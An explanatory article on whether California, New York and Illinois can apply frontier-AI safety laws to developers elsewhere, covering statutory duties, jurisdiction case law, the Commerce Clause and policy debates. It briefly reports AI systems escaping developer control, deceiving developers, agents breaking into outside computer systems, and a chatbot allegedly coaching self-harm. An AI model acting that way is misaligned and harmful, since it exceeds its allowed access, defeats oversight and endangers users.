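# Can a US State Regulate Frontier AI Models Trained and Hosted Outside Its Borders?

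## What the state laws require and how they reach developers elsewhere

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to a state agency. Developers often train such models in one state, run them on servers in another and sell access in all fifty, so much of the conduct a state wants to regulate takes place outside its borders. How far a state may regulate that conduct depends partly on the wording of its statute and partly on the US Constitution, which leaves states general power to protect their residents but gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

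Suppose a company based in Texas trains a model there, runs it on servers in Virginia and sells subscriptions to people in New York, where it has no office. New York officials want to see the results of the company's risk assessments, which its staff did in Texas.

### The duties and the penalties

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53*, or SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025), on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, dates from December 2025. The state replaced the act's text in March 2026 through S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), and the new text takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) on July 6, 2026, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights,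 2026).

The three statutes share most of their definitions, often word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training one, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

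Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it tests for and responds to dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. None of the statutes sets a maximum level of risk for a model or requires an official to judge a model safe before its release.

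The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the state in the text | None | Frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York | Only in the rule on disclosure statements |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
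| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement (owners, offices, contacts) and share of the agency's costs | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
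| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only each state's attorney general can sue for the penalties in the last row, and only large frontier developers face them. In New York and Illinois, the agency can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. The Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, as does the audit.

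Some of these duties apply when a developer releases a model, and others cover work inside the company. The transparency report is due before or when a developer "deploys" a model, which all three statutes define as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of the risk assessments. The framework, the internal-use summaries and the Illinois audit cover what staff do before a release or without one. Incident reports can concern released models or internal work, and each state's reporting form must record whether internal use played a part. The Texas company therefore has to publish a transparency report because it offers a model to customers, but its internal-use summary describes what happens in its own offices.

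### The link between the model and the state

Section 1425 of the RAISE Act limits the act to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...". The Texas company develops nothing in New York, and its model physically operates in Virginia. But the company makes the model available to subscribers in New York, which fits the definition of deployment. The definition leaves open where deployment takes place, so the company could argue that it happens at the server. A court would probably decide that it happens where the customer is, since otherwise a developer could avoid the act by moving its servers to New Jersey.

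The clause applies to models rather than conduct, so once a model is available in New York, the act's duties cover the company's handling of that model anywhere, including tests in Texas. If the company keeps a second, stronger model solely for its own engineers in Texas, that model is not developed, deployed or operating in New York, and the duty to summarize risks from internal use seems not to cover it. That might change if an engineer worked with the model from Manhattan, because the clause includes the words "in part".

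Section 1425 also does not specify who must deploy or operate the model. If a New York bank downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines, the model is operating in New York, even if the developer never dealt with anyone there. Section 1428, the rule on disclosure statements, is narrower. Under it, no large frontier developer may itself "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in whole or in part in the state without a current statement on file.

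Illinois adopted nearly the same wording as section 1428 for its disclosure statement but enacted no general clause like section 1425. Its rules on frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incidents do not expressly require a developer to have a link to Illinois. The full text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no territorial clause for the bill's developer duties.

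Courts presume that a state legislature meant to regulate within the state, even if the statute has no clause limiting its geographic reach. Under this presumption, which the California Supreme Court applied in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), a California statute does not govern events outside the state unless that intention is clear or can reasonably be inferred from the act's language, purpose, subject matter or history. The court held that California's overtime law protected nonresident employees of the software company Oracle while they worked in California, but that the state's unfair competition law did not cover their claims for overtime worked in other states. In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), the court took a more flexible approach, asking which connections to California are enough to trigger the particular provision. For the contents of wage statements, it was enough that pilots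 and flight attendants who did not work mainly in any one state were based in California.

New York's highest court relied on a similar presumption in *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012), an antitrust case about a London reinsurance market. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court limited the state's consumer fraud act to transactions whose circumstances occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

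Applying SB 53 to a company headquartered in California raises little difficulty, because people there write the framework, decide on releases and send the reports, even if the chips are in Texas. Against a company based in Texas, California's attorney general would have to show that selling to Californians is a sufficient connection to the state. The act gives that argument some support, since the legislature's findings refer to timely information for "the government and the public" and courts must construe the act liberally. The company would reply that California's legislature could have written a territorial clause, as New York's did, but chose not to. A court might well accept the connection for a transparency report on a model that Californians use, but reject it for a model used only inside the company's offices in Texas.

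The compute threshold also limits the laws' reach. If a developer trains a highly capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, that model is not a frontier model under any of the three statutes, and its release triggers no mandatory transparency report, wherever its users live. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into stages. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, 10^25. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year, beginning by January 1, 2027. SB 53's whistleblower rules already protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report catastrophic dangers from any of its general-purpose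 models, including those below the threshold.

### Three separate legal questions

Even where a statute covers the Texas company on its wording, the company has three further grounds on which it might resist.

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power to bind a particular defendant, and it depends on the defendant's contacts with the state. If a New York court lacks this power, it must dismiss the case even if the statute is valid.

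Even when New York's courts have jurisdiction over a company, the Constitution can limit the state's power to govern the company's conduct in Texas or to burden trade among the states. The main source of these limits is the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce.

Valid federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. California's legislators anticipated this and provided that SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

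Resolving one of these questions in the state's favor does not resolve the other two. A New York court might clearly have jurisdiction over the Texas company and still hold that New York cannot regulate its training runs. Even if the law is constitutional, it may be bad policy, and whether a state is the right body to make such rules is a policy question.

### Personal jurisdiction

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment lets a state's courts bind an outsider only if the outsider has sufficient contacts with the state. The Supreme Court distinguishes two forms of this power. General jurisdiction covers any claim, wherever it arose, but a corporation is normally subject to it only where it is "at home". Since *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), that has nearly always meant the state of incorporation and the state of the principal place of business. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered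 in San Francisco, so California's attorney general can sue them in California courts wherever they train their models. The Texas company is at home in Texas and in its state of incorporation, often Delaware, and large sales in New York would not make it at home there.

New York therefore needs specific jurisdiction, which has three requirements. The company must have purposefully availed itself of the state, meaning that it chose to do business there. The claim must arise out of or relate to the company's dealings in the state. And it must be reasonable to make the company defend itself there. The company doesn't need a physical presence in the state. In *Burger King v. Rudzewicz* (1985), a Florida court could hear a case against a Michigan restaurant owner because he had signed a long-term franchise contract with the chain's Florida headquarters.

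*Ford v. Montana* (2021) is closely relevant to AI because it also involved a product that crossed several state lines. A Montana woman died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. Ford had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and sold it in Washington, and later owners had brought it to Montana. Ford argued that the claim did not arise from its business in Montana because nothing it did there had caused the death. The Court ruled for the plaintiff without dissent, holding that a claim need only "relate to" the defendant's business in the state. Ford had advertised, sold and serviced that model in Montana for years. By this reasoning, it hardly matters that an AI company's engineers work in Texas and its servers are in Virginia if it sells the model to New Yorkers and the case concerns that model.

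In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a further defense by online businesses, that they serve the whole country alike and aim at no state in particular. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy clothes from an online shop whose payments ran through Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company. He alleged that Shopify had put tracking software on the phone without his consent and used the data to build a profile of him. A smaller panel had found no jurisdiction because Shopify treated Californians like everyone else. An enlarged ("en banc") panel held that Shopify did not need to have singled out California, because it had knowingly reached into a device it knew to be there as part of its regular business. Judge Consuelo Callahan dissented, objecting that jurisdiction would now travel with the customer's phone.

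*Briskin* does not bind New York courts, which must also have jurisdiction under the state's own "long-arm" statute. That statute covers, among others, a defendant that transacts business in the state or contracts to supply goods or services there, if the claim arises from that business or contract.

A developer with paying New York users would have a weak defense under these rules. It accepts their money, agrees to terms of service with them and provides the model continuously. A claim that it published no transparency report for the model they use would relate to that business about as directly as the crash related to Ford's. Its defense would be somewhat stronger against a claim about an internal-use summary. The Supreme Court held in *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017) that heavy sales of a drug in California did not allow the state's courts to hear claims by people who had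 neither bought nor taken it there. New York would answer that it requires the summary because the same model is on sale in New York.

A developer that only posts open weights, which anyone can download and run for free, has a much stronger defense against being sued in New York. The Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that jurisdiction depends on the defendant's own contacts with the state, so other people's use of the model there would not be enough, even if thousands of New Yorkers ran it. Even *Briskin* depended on what Shopify itself did to a device in California, whereas a developer has no continuing contact with a stranger's computer that runs its weights. Paid support, a hosted version or a license negotiated with a New York firm would change the analysis. Section 1425 of New York's statute therefore covers a model that operates in the state through no act of its developer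 there, but the attorney general might be unable to sue that developer in New York. This may affect few developers in practice, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue usually has business in New York. But that business would still have to relate to the claim, and selling advertisements in the state might not relate to posting weights.

A foreign lab that sells subscriptions directly to New Yorkers is in much the same position as the Texas company, though courts weigh the burden of a distant lawsuit more carefully. A foreign lab that sells through an independent American cloud provider can cite *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011). In that case, an English manufacturer used a distributor to market its metal-cutting machines to the United States as a whole. No more than four reached New Jersey, where one injured a worker. The Supreme Court found no jurisdiction in New Jersey,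 although no single opinion won a majority. Federal courts can sometimes add up a foreign defendant's contacts with the entire country, but only for claims under federal law, not when a state is enforcing its own statute. Collecting a penalty would be even harder, because courts abroad traditionally refuse to enforce another government's penalties, so New York would need to find assets in the United States.

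A state can also gain jurisdiction over an out-of-state company through the company's consent. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which companies that register to do business there accept the general jurisdiction of its courts. Neither New York nor Illinois included such a term in its disclosure statement for AI developers.

### Suits under general consumer law

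States without a frontier statute have already sued a developer. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits rely on consumer protection laws that do not mention computing operations. The Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and that the company deceives its users. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the demands go well beyond the chatbot and would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

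Florida acted first and has asked for more. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, and on September 28 asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. The injunction would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, forbid OpenAI to misrepresent the product's safety, and stop it from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier's motion relies on OpenAI's own calls for regulation ("They have asked the government to tie them to the mast") and on incidents in which the company's agents broke into outside computer systems.

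The argument over jurisdiction in Florida has so far been about whether a state or federal court should hear the case. By July the case was before federal judge Aileen Cannon, and the state was seeking its return to Highlands County (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The federal court sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling does not decide whether Florida's courts have personal jurisdiction over the defendants. After *Ford*, personal jurisdiction over OpenAI looks easy to establish, since the company sells ChatGPT in Florida and the claims concern Floridians who use it. Altman requires a separate analysis because courts assess each defendant's own contacts with the state, and a company's contacts do not automatically count as its executive's. OpenAI's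 public reply to the eight later suits, as quoted by the Associated Press and Xinhua, discusses parental controls and other safeguards but does not object to the courts' power over the company.

Personal jurisdiction would not by itself prevent an order against development, because a court with power over a defendant can order it to act, or stop acting, in another state and can punish disobedience as contempt. An objection to such an order has to rest on the limits on what a state may regulate, and here a halt to development differs greatly from a disclosure duty. The RAISE Act lets the Texas company train any model it wants if it publishes its framework and files its reports. If it finds those terms unacceptable, it can leave the act's scope under section 1425 by withdrawing the model from New York. Withdrawing from Florida would not satisfy a Florida order not to build a model. Obeying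 that order would keep the model out of every state, including those whose laws allow it.

The Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not impose economic sanctions on a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. That case concerned punitive damages, so it does not settle whether a state can obtain an injunction, and Florida can argue that it is protecting Floridians from a product that will reach them once it exists. But while OpenAI could comply with the order Florida requests on minors by checking the ages of users in Florida, the order it requests on new models would change what OpenAI's engineers may do in San Francisco.

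## The main positions and who holds them

Even if a state can lawfully control how engineers elsewhere build AI models, it may be unwise to do so. Some investors, startup groups and free-market think tanks want states to punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the regulation of model development to Congress. Dean Ball, a policy writer who served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Trump, favors a federal disclosure law combined with a temporary hold on some kinds of state law. The legislators who sponsored SB 53 and the RAISE Act believe a state may set terms for any company that does business with its residents, wherever that company builds its product.

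### Uses for the states, development for Congress

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, has made the fullest case for leaving the regulation of AI development to Congress. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, which the firm published on September 2, 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy propose that Congress govern "the national AI market" while states police harmful uses within their borders. New York could then punish fraud or discrimination that someone commits with a chatbot, but it could not tell a company in Seattle or Austin what to publish about its safety tests. They add that states gain no extra power under the dormant Commerce Clause when Congress has not legislated.

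The main worry is a "patchwork" of different rules from fifty legislatures for a product that is the same everywhere. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, made a technical version of this argument in early 2026. They write that a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest differently, but even the richest lab lacks the resources to train separate models to meet two standards. A change that satisfied one state would also alter the answers users get in every other state.

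Thierer and Frazier concede that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more moderate than earlier drafts. They mainly object to New York and California setting national standards for labs outside their borders. They want Congress to "federalize those standards" by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the federal standards agency, issue similar guidelines. Thierer had cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as precedents for national rules in September 2025, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*.

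The argument about training doesn't fit the frontier statutes well, because none of them requires a developer to train a model differently for one state. A single framework could satisfy all three states if it covered everything any of them requires. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) made a similar point about New York's act, which "harmonizes directly with existing rules" and so adds little to the patchwork. The states still differ on points such as the deadlines for incident reports and the Illinois audit, but a company can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point. The patchwork argument is stronger against laws that would affect how a model behaves, such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which Perault and Ramaswamy also criticize.

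Opponents of state regulation often cite the number of AI bills. Perault and Ramaswamy counted more than 1,000 proposals in 2025, and Thierer and Frazier counted more than 1,200, of which more than 180 passed. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) replied that few bills become law and that most are narrow or have little substance. It counted 219 signed bills, 62 percent of them in states that Trump won in 2024. Very few of these laws deal with catastrophic risk.

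Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the cost falls hardest on "Little Tech", their name for startups and open-source developers. A large company can assign the paperwork to its existing lawyers, while a startup may not have a general counsel. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) says that Engine, a group that speaks for startups, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act on similar grounds. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, also campaigned against the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025) reported that the network had signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against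 this and other bills.

Most of the claim about small firms fails because of the statutes' thresholds. A startup that has never trained a frontier model has no duties as a frontier developer, and one with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to produce a framework and faces no civil penalty. In California, the requirements for its transparency report are also "less stringent" than those for a large developer's, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The RAISE bill that Perault and Ramaswamy criticized also had a high threshold, of more than $100 million spent on computing power for training. Europe's privacy law has no comparable threshold, so the study of its effects is weak evidence for the claim.

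Small firms could still suffer indirectly if large developers stopped releasing open weights for them to build on. In June 2025, the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, warned that the RAISE Act would curb open-source development and that companies would probably not offer advanced models in New York (Andrews, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). The bill then barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the text New York enacted in March 2026 does not, so the threat to open weights is now much smaller.

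A harder objection to letting states regulate only the uses of AI is that such laws mostly apply after the harm is done. In the Assembly's debate on the RAISE Act, its sponsor Alex Bores said that judge-made common law already covers liability after the fact. The bill was meant to make developers plan for extreme cases. Someone who kills fifty people with a model's help may be dead, abroad or unable to pay by the time a state can act. Perault and Ramaswamy would reply that this is a reason for Congress, not New York, to regulate developers.

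### Dean Ball's federal alternative

Ball was an early critic of state AI bills, including SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but was fairly positive about its successor and the RAISE Act. In *What's up with the States?*, an essay published on August 21, 2025 in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, Ball called both bills technically sophisticated and praised them for letting developers decide how to manage risk. In Ball's view, they applied to the largest companies, with "minimal risk to startups", and gave the United States a lighter alternative to the European Union's code of practice for AI. Ball found the catastrophic risks they address "believable enough" but was far more alarmed by laws in Nevada and Illinois that restrict the use of AI for mental health.

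Ball worried mostly about what SB 53 might lead to. Once a state requires companies to publish safety plans, Ball argued, a later legislature can easily start dictating what the plans contain. Ball also thought that audits might become a formality, and that the definition of a critical safety incident seemed broad enough to produce a very large number of reports. California addressed some of these concerns before enacting the bill. The final text requires no audit, and it counts a model's deception of its developer as an incident only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is close to the change Ball had suggested. The worry about later legislatures looks better founded, since Illinois borrowed most of the same framework within ten months and added a yearly independent audit.

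On October 2, 2025, Ball published a draft federal law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It has four parts:

- Existing common law continues to apply to AI, so people whom a system harms can still sue.
- Developers that spend above a set amount on AI research must disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. Ball based this duty on SB 53.
- Developers of widely used language models must publish a "model specification", a document that sets out how they intend the model to behave, with an annex on any changes they make for children.
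- For three years, states may not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

The disclosure duties would be permanent, while the limit on state laws would expire. States could still apply their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy, and could regulate how in-state professionals and schools use AI, but they could not make developers change their systems "simply to serve customers in the state". A frontier disclosure law like the RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed, would fall within the restricted categories.

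Ball's proposal differs considerably from the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 that summer. The moratorium would have restrained the states without imposing any federal duties on developers, while Ball proposed restraining the states for three years in exchange for permanent disclosure duties. Ball acknowledged that preemption is an awkward tool when nobody agrees on what the national rules should be, but still preferred it because AI seemed too new for detailed statutes and because the number of state laws would hold the technology back even if they did not conflict.

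In August 2025, Ball described the seriousness of the problem as "unresolved" and dismissed the vast majority of the 1,000 bills as harmless. By mid-January 2026, Ball's view of the states had hardened. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Ball considered a true patchwork "perhaps even likely" and wrote that preemption "must be expansive", though short of an outright ban. Ball's examples included a New York bill that would make developers list the web address of every source of training data, and a Tennessee bill that would make it a felony to train a model that can form an emotional relationship with a user. Ball wrote that many of the new bills had effects outside the state. But Ball did not cite SB 53 or the RAISE Act as examples, so the case for broader preemption is based on other kinds of state law.

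Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that disclosure alone is too weak. On the group's reading, a company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that "we do essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group preferred the original RAISE bill, which required reasonable protections. Ball answers that prescriptive rules on how to reduce such risks would probably cause more problems than they solved.

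The other criticism is that states would give up too much. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft released in 2026 by two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It broadly resembles Ball's bargain, with frontier disclosure duties and a three-year limit on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Ball's list of four categories is narrower than a general ban, but it would still have stopped states from strengthening disclosure rules that proved inadequate.

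### Terms for doing business with a state's residents

In an October 21, 2025 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed how far SB 53 should reach. The guest was Scott Wiener, the state senator from San Francisco who wrote the act. Frazier, one of the hosts, asked why California resists other states' attempts to apply their abortion laws to its residents but welcomes an AI law with national effects.

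Wiener acknowledged the national effects. "If you're doing business in our state, you have to follow certain rules," he said, and he distinguished this from imprisoning someone from another state for helping with an abortion. He added that punishing help with abortion is bad and protecting the public from a chemical attack is good, an argument that would not persuade a state that disagreed about abortion. His argument about doing business in the state is more useful because it applies to any state's law, regardless of its aims. However, the text of SB 53 does not limit the law to companies doing business in the state, so a court would have to infer that limit.

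Wiener was less sure about the constitutional limits on states. He said Congress could take over the field if it chose to, when asked whether some AI decisions belong to Congress alone. He answered only "maybe" on whether the Commerce Clause might block the states even without a federal law, then stressed their broad power to protect residents from harm.

Alan Rozenshtein, the other host and a law professor at the University of Minnesota, doubted that the dormant Commerce Clause forbids laws like SB 53 but questioned whether they are good policy. He argued that a state has good reason to regulate its own data centers, or the use of AI by its landlords and employers. But how Anthropic or OpenAI builds its next model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, and California has power over these companies largely because they happened to settle there. He suggested that regulating model development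 is a job for Congress.

Wiener replied mainly by pointing to Congress's record. California passed laws on net neutrality and data privacy in 2018, and seven years later Congress had passed no law on either. He agreed that fifty different sets of rules would be "not ideal" and wanted states to coordinate. He would welcome a strong federal law but feared a weak one that overrode state law.

The New York sponsors have made much the same argument about federal inaction. State Senator Andrew Gounardes told Transformer that "Congress can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". Bores preferred a federal law in principle but said that "the optimal version is one that exists". He has also argued that the burden is small because the act builds on promises that leading developers had already made to the White House and at a 2024 summit in Seoul. He said some companies then released models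 without publishing the safety information they had promised, and he argued that a legal minimum would keep competition from weakening those commitments. In the Assembly debate, Bores cited an estimate from an opponent's memo that compliance would take one full-time employee. The estimate did not come from a developer, so it is at best a rough guide.

In August 2025 the two sponsors argued against the claim that leading developers could not meet such rules, pointing out that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice (New York State Senate, 2025). The example shows that companies can adapt to disclosure rules from outside their home state, but not that they could easily handle fifty such codes, and they had signed this one voluntarily.

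On December 14, 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Bores responded to a presidential order that encouraged the US attorney general to sue over burdensome state AI laws. He said in KAXE's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025) that the government and companies had always been free to sue over such laws "and yet none had". The lack of lawsuits was weak evidence that the laws were sound, since the RAISE Act was still unsigned and SB 53 had not taken effect.

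The two governors have been more open about wanting national influence. In his signing statement for SB 53, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom defended California's role in shaping policy "beyond our borders", especially when there is no comprehensive federal framework. Hochul wrote on social media that New York's act set the "national standard". Thierer and Frazier cite this as a sign of overreach. The governors' supporters can answer that offering other states a model to copy is different from governing their residents. But a developer with a single national product may have to follow New York's rules everywhere, whether or not any other state copies them.

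### Where the views part

The two sides disagree about whether the state is regulating deployment or development. The sponsors see the statutes as setting a condition on access to their residents. Perault and Ramaswamy see a rule that makes a Seattle company publish information about decisions its staff made and tests they ran entirely outside New York. They also object that the threshold depends on training, wherever it happens. Each side has a point, because the statutes require both transparency reports on released models and accounts of internal work. Even the legal memo in American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* puts states on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies deploy or sell within the state.

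**Whether a developer can comply for one state alone.** A company that sells subscriptions can try to block users in New York, although Perault and Ramaswamy note that users can easily get around such blocks. A developer that releases open weights has no practical way to keep them out of one state. A company also can't limit its safety disclosures to risks in New York, and it can't raise prices to recover the cost from people who use a free version. The sponsors can reply that one published report serves every state and doesn't force the company to change its product elsewhere. That reply works for disclosure but would not work for a rule on how to train a model.

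**Whether the benefits are local.** Perault and Ramaswamy argue that paperwork does little for safety, since a malicious developer could file every document and still release a harmful model. They also fear that it would distract small companies from more routine safety problems. Wiener expects much of the benefit to come from publicity. A developer is allowed to admit that it has no safety policy, but the public reaction should deter nearly all of them from doing so. If that works, it will make people safer everywhere, not only in New York and California. Rozenshtein sees such widely shared benefits as a reason for national rules. Wiener answers that a state need not leave its own residents unprotected just because others would benefit too.

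**Who should act while Congress does not.** Most people on all sides say they would prefer a good federal law, but they disagree about what it should contain and what states may do in the meantime. Perault and Ramaswamy hold that federal inaction doesn't change the limits on state power, while the sponsors hold that it makes state action necessary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) named California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions most able to bind frontier developers. That helps explain why California moved first, but does less to justify similar laws in New York or Illinois. Federal inaction may continue. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written after the November midterms, notes that many members of the new Congress want stronger AI regulation, but that any bill must survive a possible veto from a president who favors light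 regulation.

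## What the Commerce Clause allows after the pork case

Unless Congress displaces the state laws, a developer that objects to their geographic reach has to rely mainly on the dormant Commerce Clause, from which courts have drawn three limits on states. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to protect its own. It may not directly control business that takes place wholly in other states, though the reach of this extraterritoriality limit is uncertain. And under Pike balancing, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

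The rule against discrimination is the core of the doctrine, but it does little to help AI developers. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws treats in-state and out-of-state businesses differently. A challenger could argue that New York's and Illinois's laws mostly burden out-of-state companies in practice, since the leading developers are headquartered in California. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running gas stations, and because the state had no oil producers, the ban fell entirely on out-of-state companies. The Court upheld it because other out-of-state gas station chains could still compete there.

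### Proposition 12

The leading decision on the other two limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It concerned Proposition 12, a ballot measure Californians approved in 2018. The measure bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or from their offspring, if the farmer kept the breeding pigs in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. The ban applies wherever the farm is, and California imports almost all of its pork.

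Two farm groups sued, alleging that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2 percent, or more than $13 a pig, and that producers would have to invest between $290 million and $348 million. Meatpackers cut up each pig and sell the parts to different buyers around the country, so the groups said that even farmers with no interest in California would have to comply. No court tested these figures, because the lower courts dismissed the case at the outset and the Justices asked only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation.

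The farm groups conceded that Proposition 12 did not discriminate, but argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law whose "practical effect" is to control commerce elsewhere. All nine Justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, explained that the older cases behind this argument concerned protectionist laws in New York and Connecticut, which tied the prices of milk, liquor and beer to prices in other states. A broader rule would threaten many ordinary laws, because state taxes, environmental rules and libel laws all influence what people do elsewhere.

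The Court left some limits on a state's reach. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four Justices had concluded that Illinois could not directly regulate securities deals that took place wholly outside the state between people with no connection to it. Gorsuch distinguished Proposition 12 from the Illinois law because it covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. He also accepted that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins. For example, a state may not prosecute another state's citizen for acts elsewhere that neither caused nor were intended to cause harm within its borders.

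The decision gives New York a strong answer to the complaint that the RAISE Act regulates decisions made in other states. Proposition 12 in effect sets the size of pig pens in Iowa, but the Court treated it as a rule about sales in California.

### Six votes for balancing, four on the burden

The balancing test takes its name from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state. The grower would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. The Court held that Arizona's interest in how growers packed and labeled melons was too slight to justify that burden.

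The pork producers lost their own Pike claim 5 to 4, but no single reason for rejecting it won a majority:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Constitution forbid nearly all state laws that control commerce elsewhere in practice? | None | All nine |
| Can courts weigh economic burdens against moral and health benefits like these? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett (Part IV-B) |
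| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan (Part IV-C) |

The producers therefore had six votes for balancing and five for a substantial burden, and still lost because of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote. She agreed with the dissenters that the alleged costs were pervasive and fell mainly outside California, but she thought a court could not weigh them against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. If she had considered the two comparable, she would have let the claim proceed.

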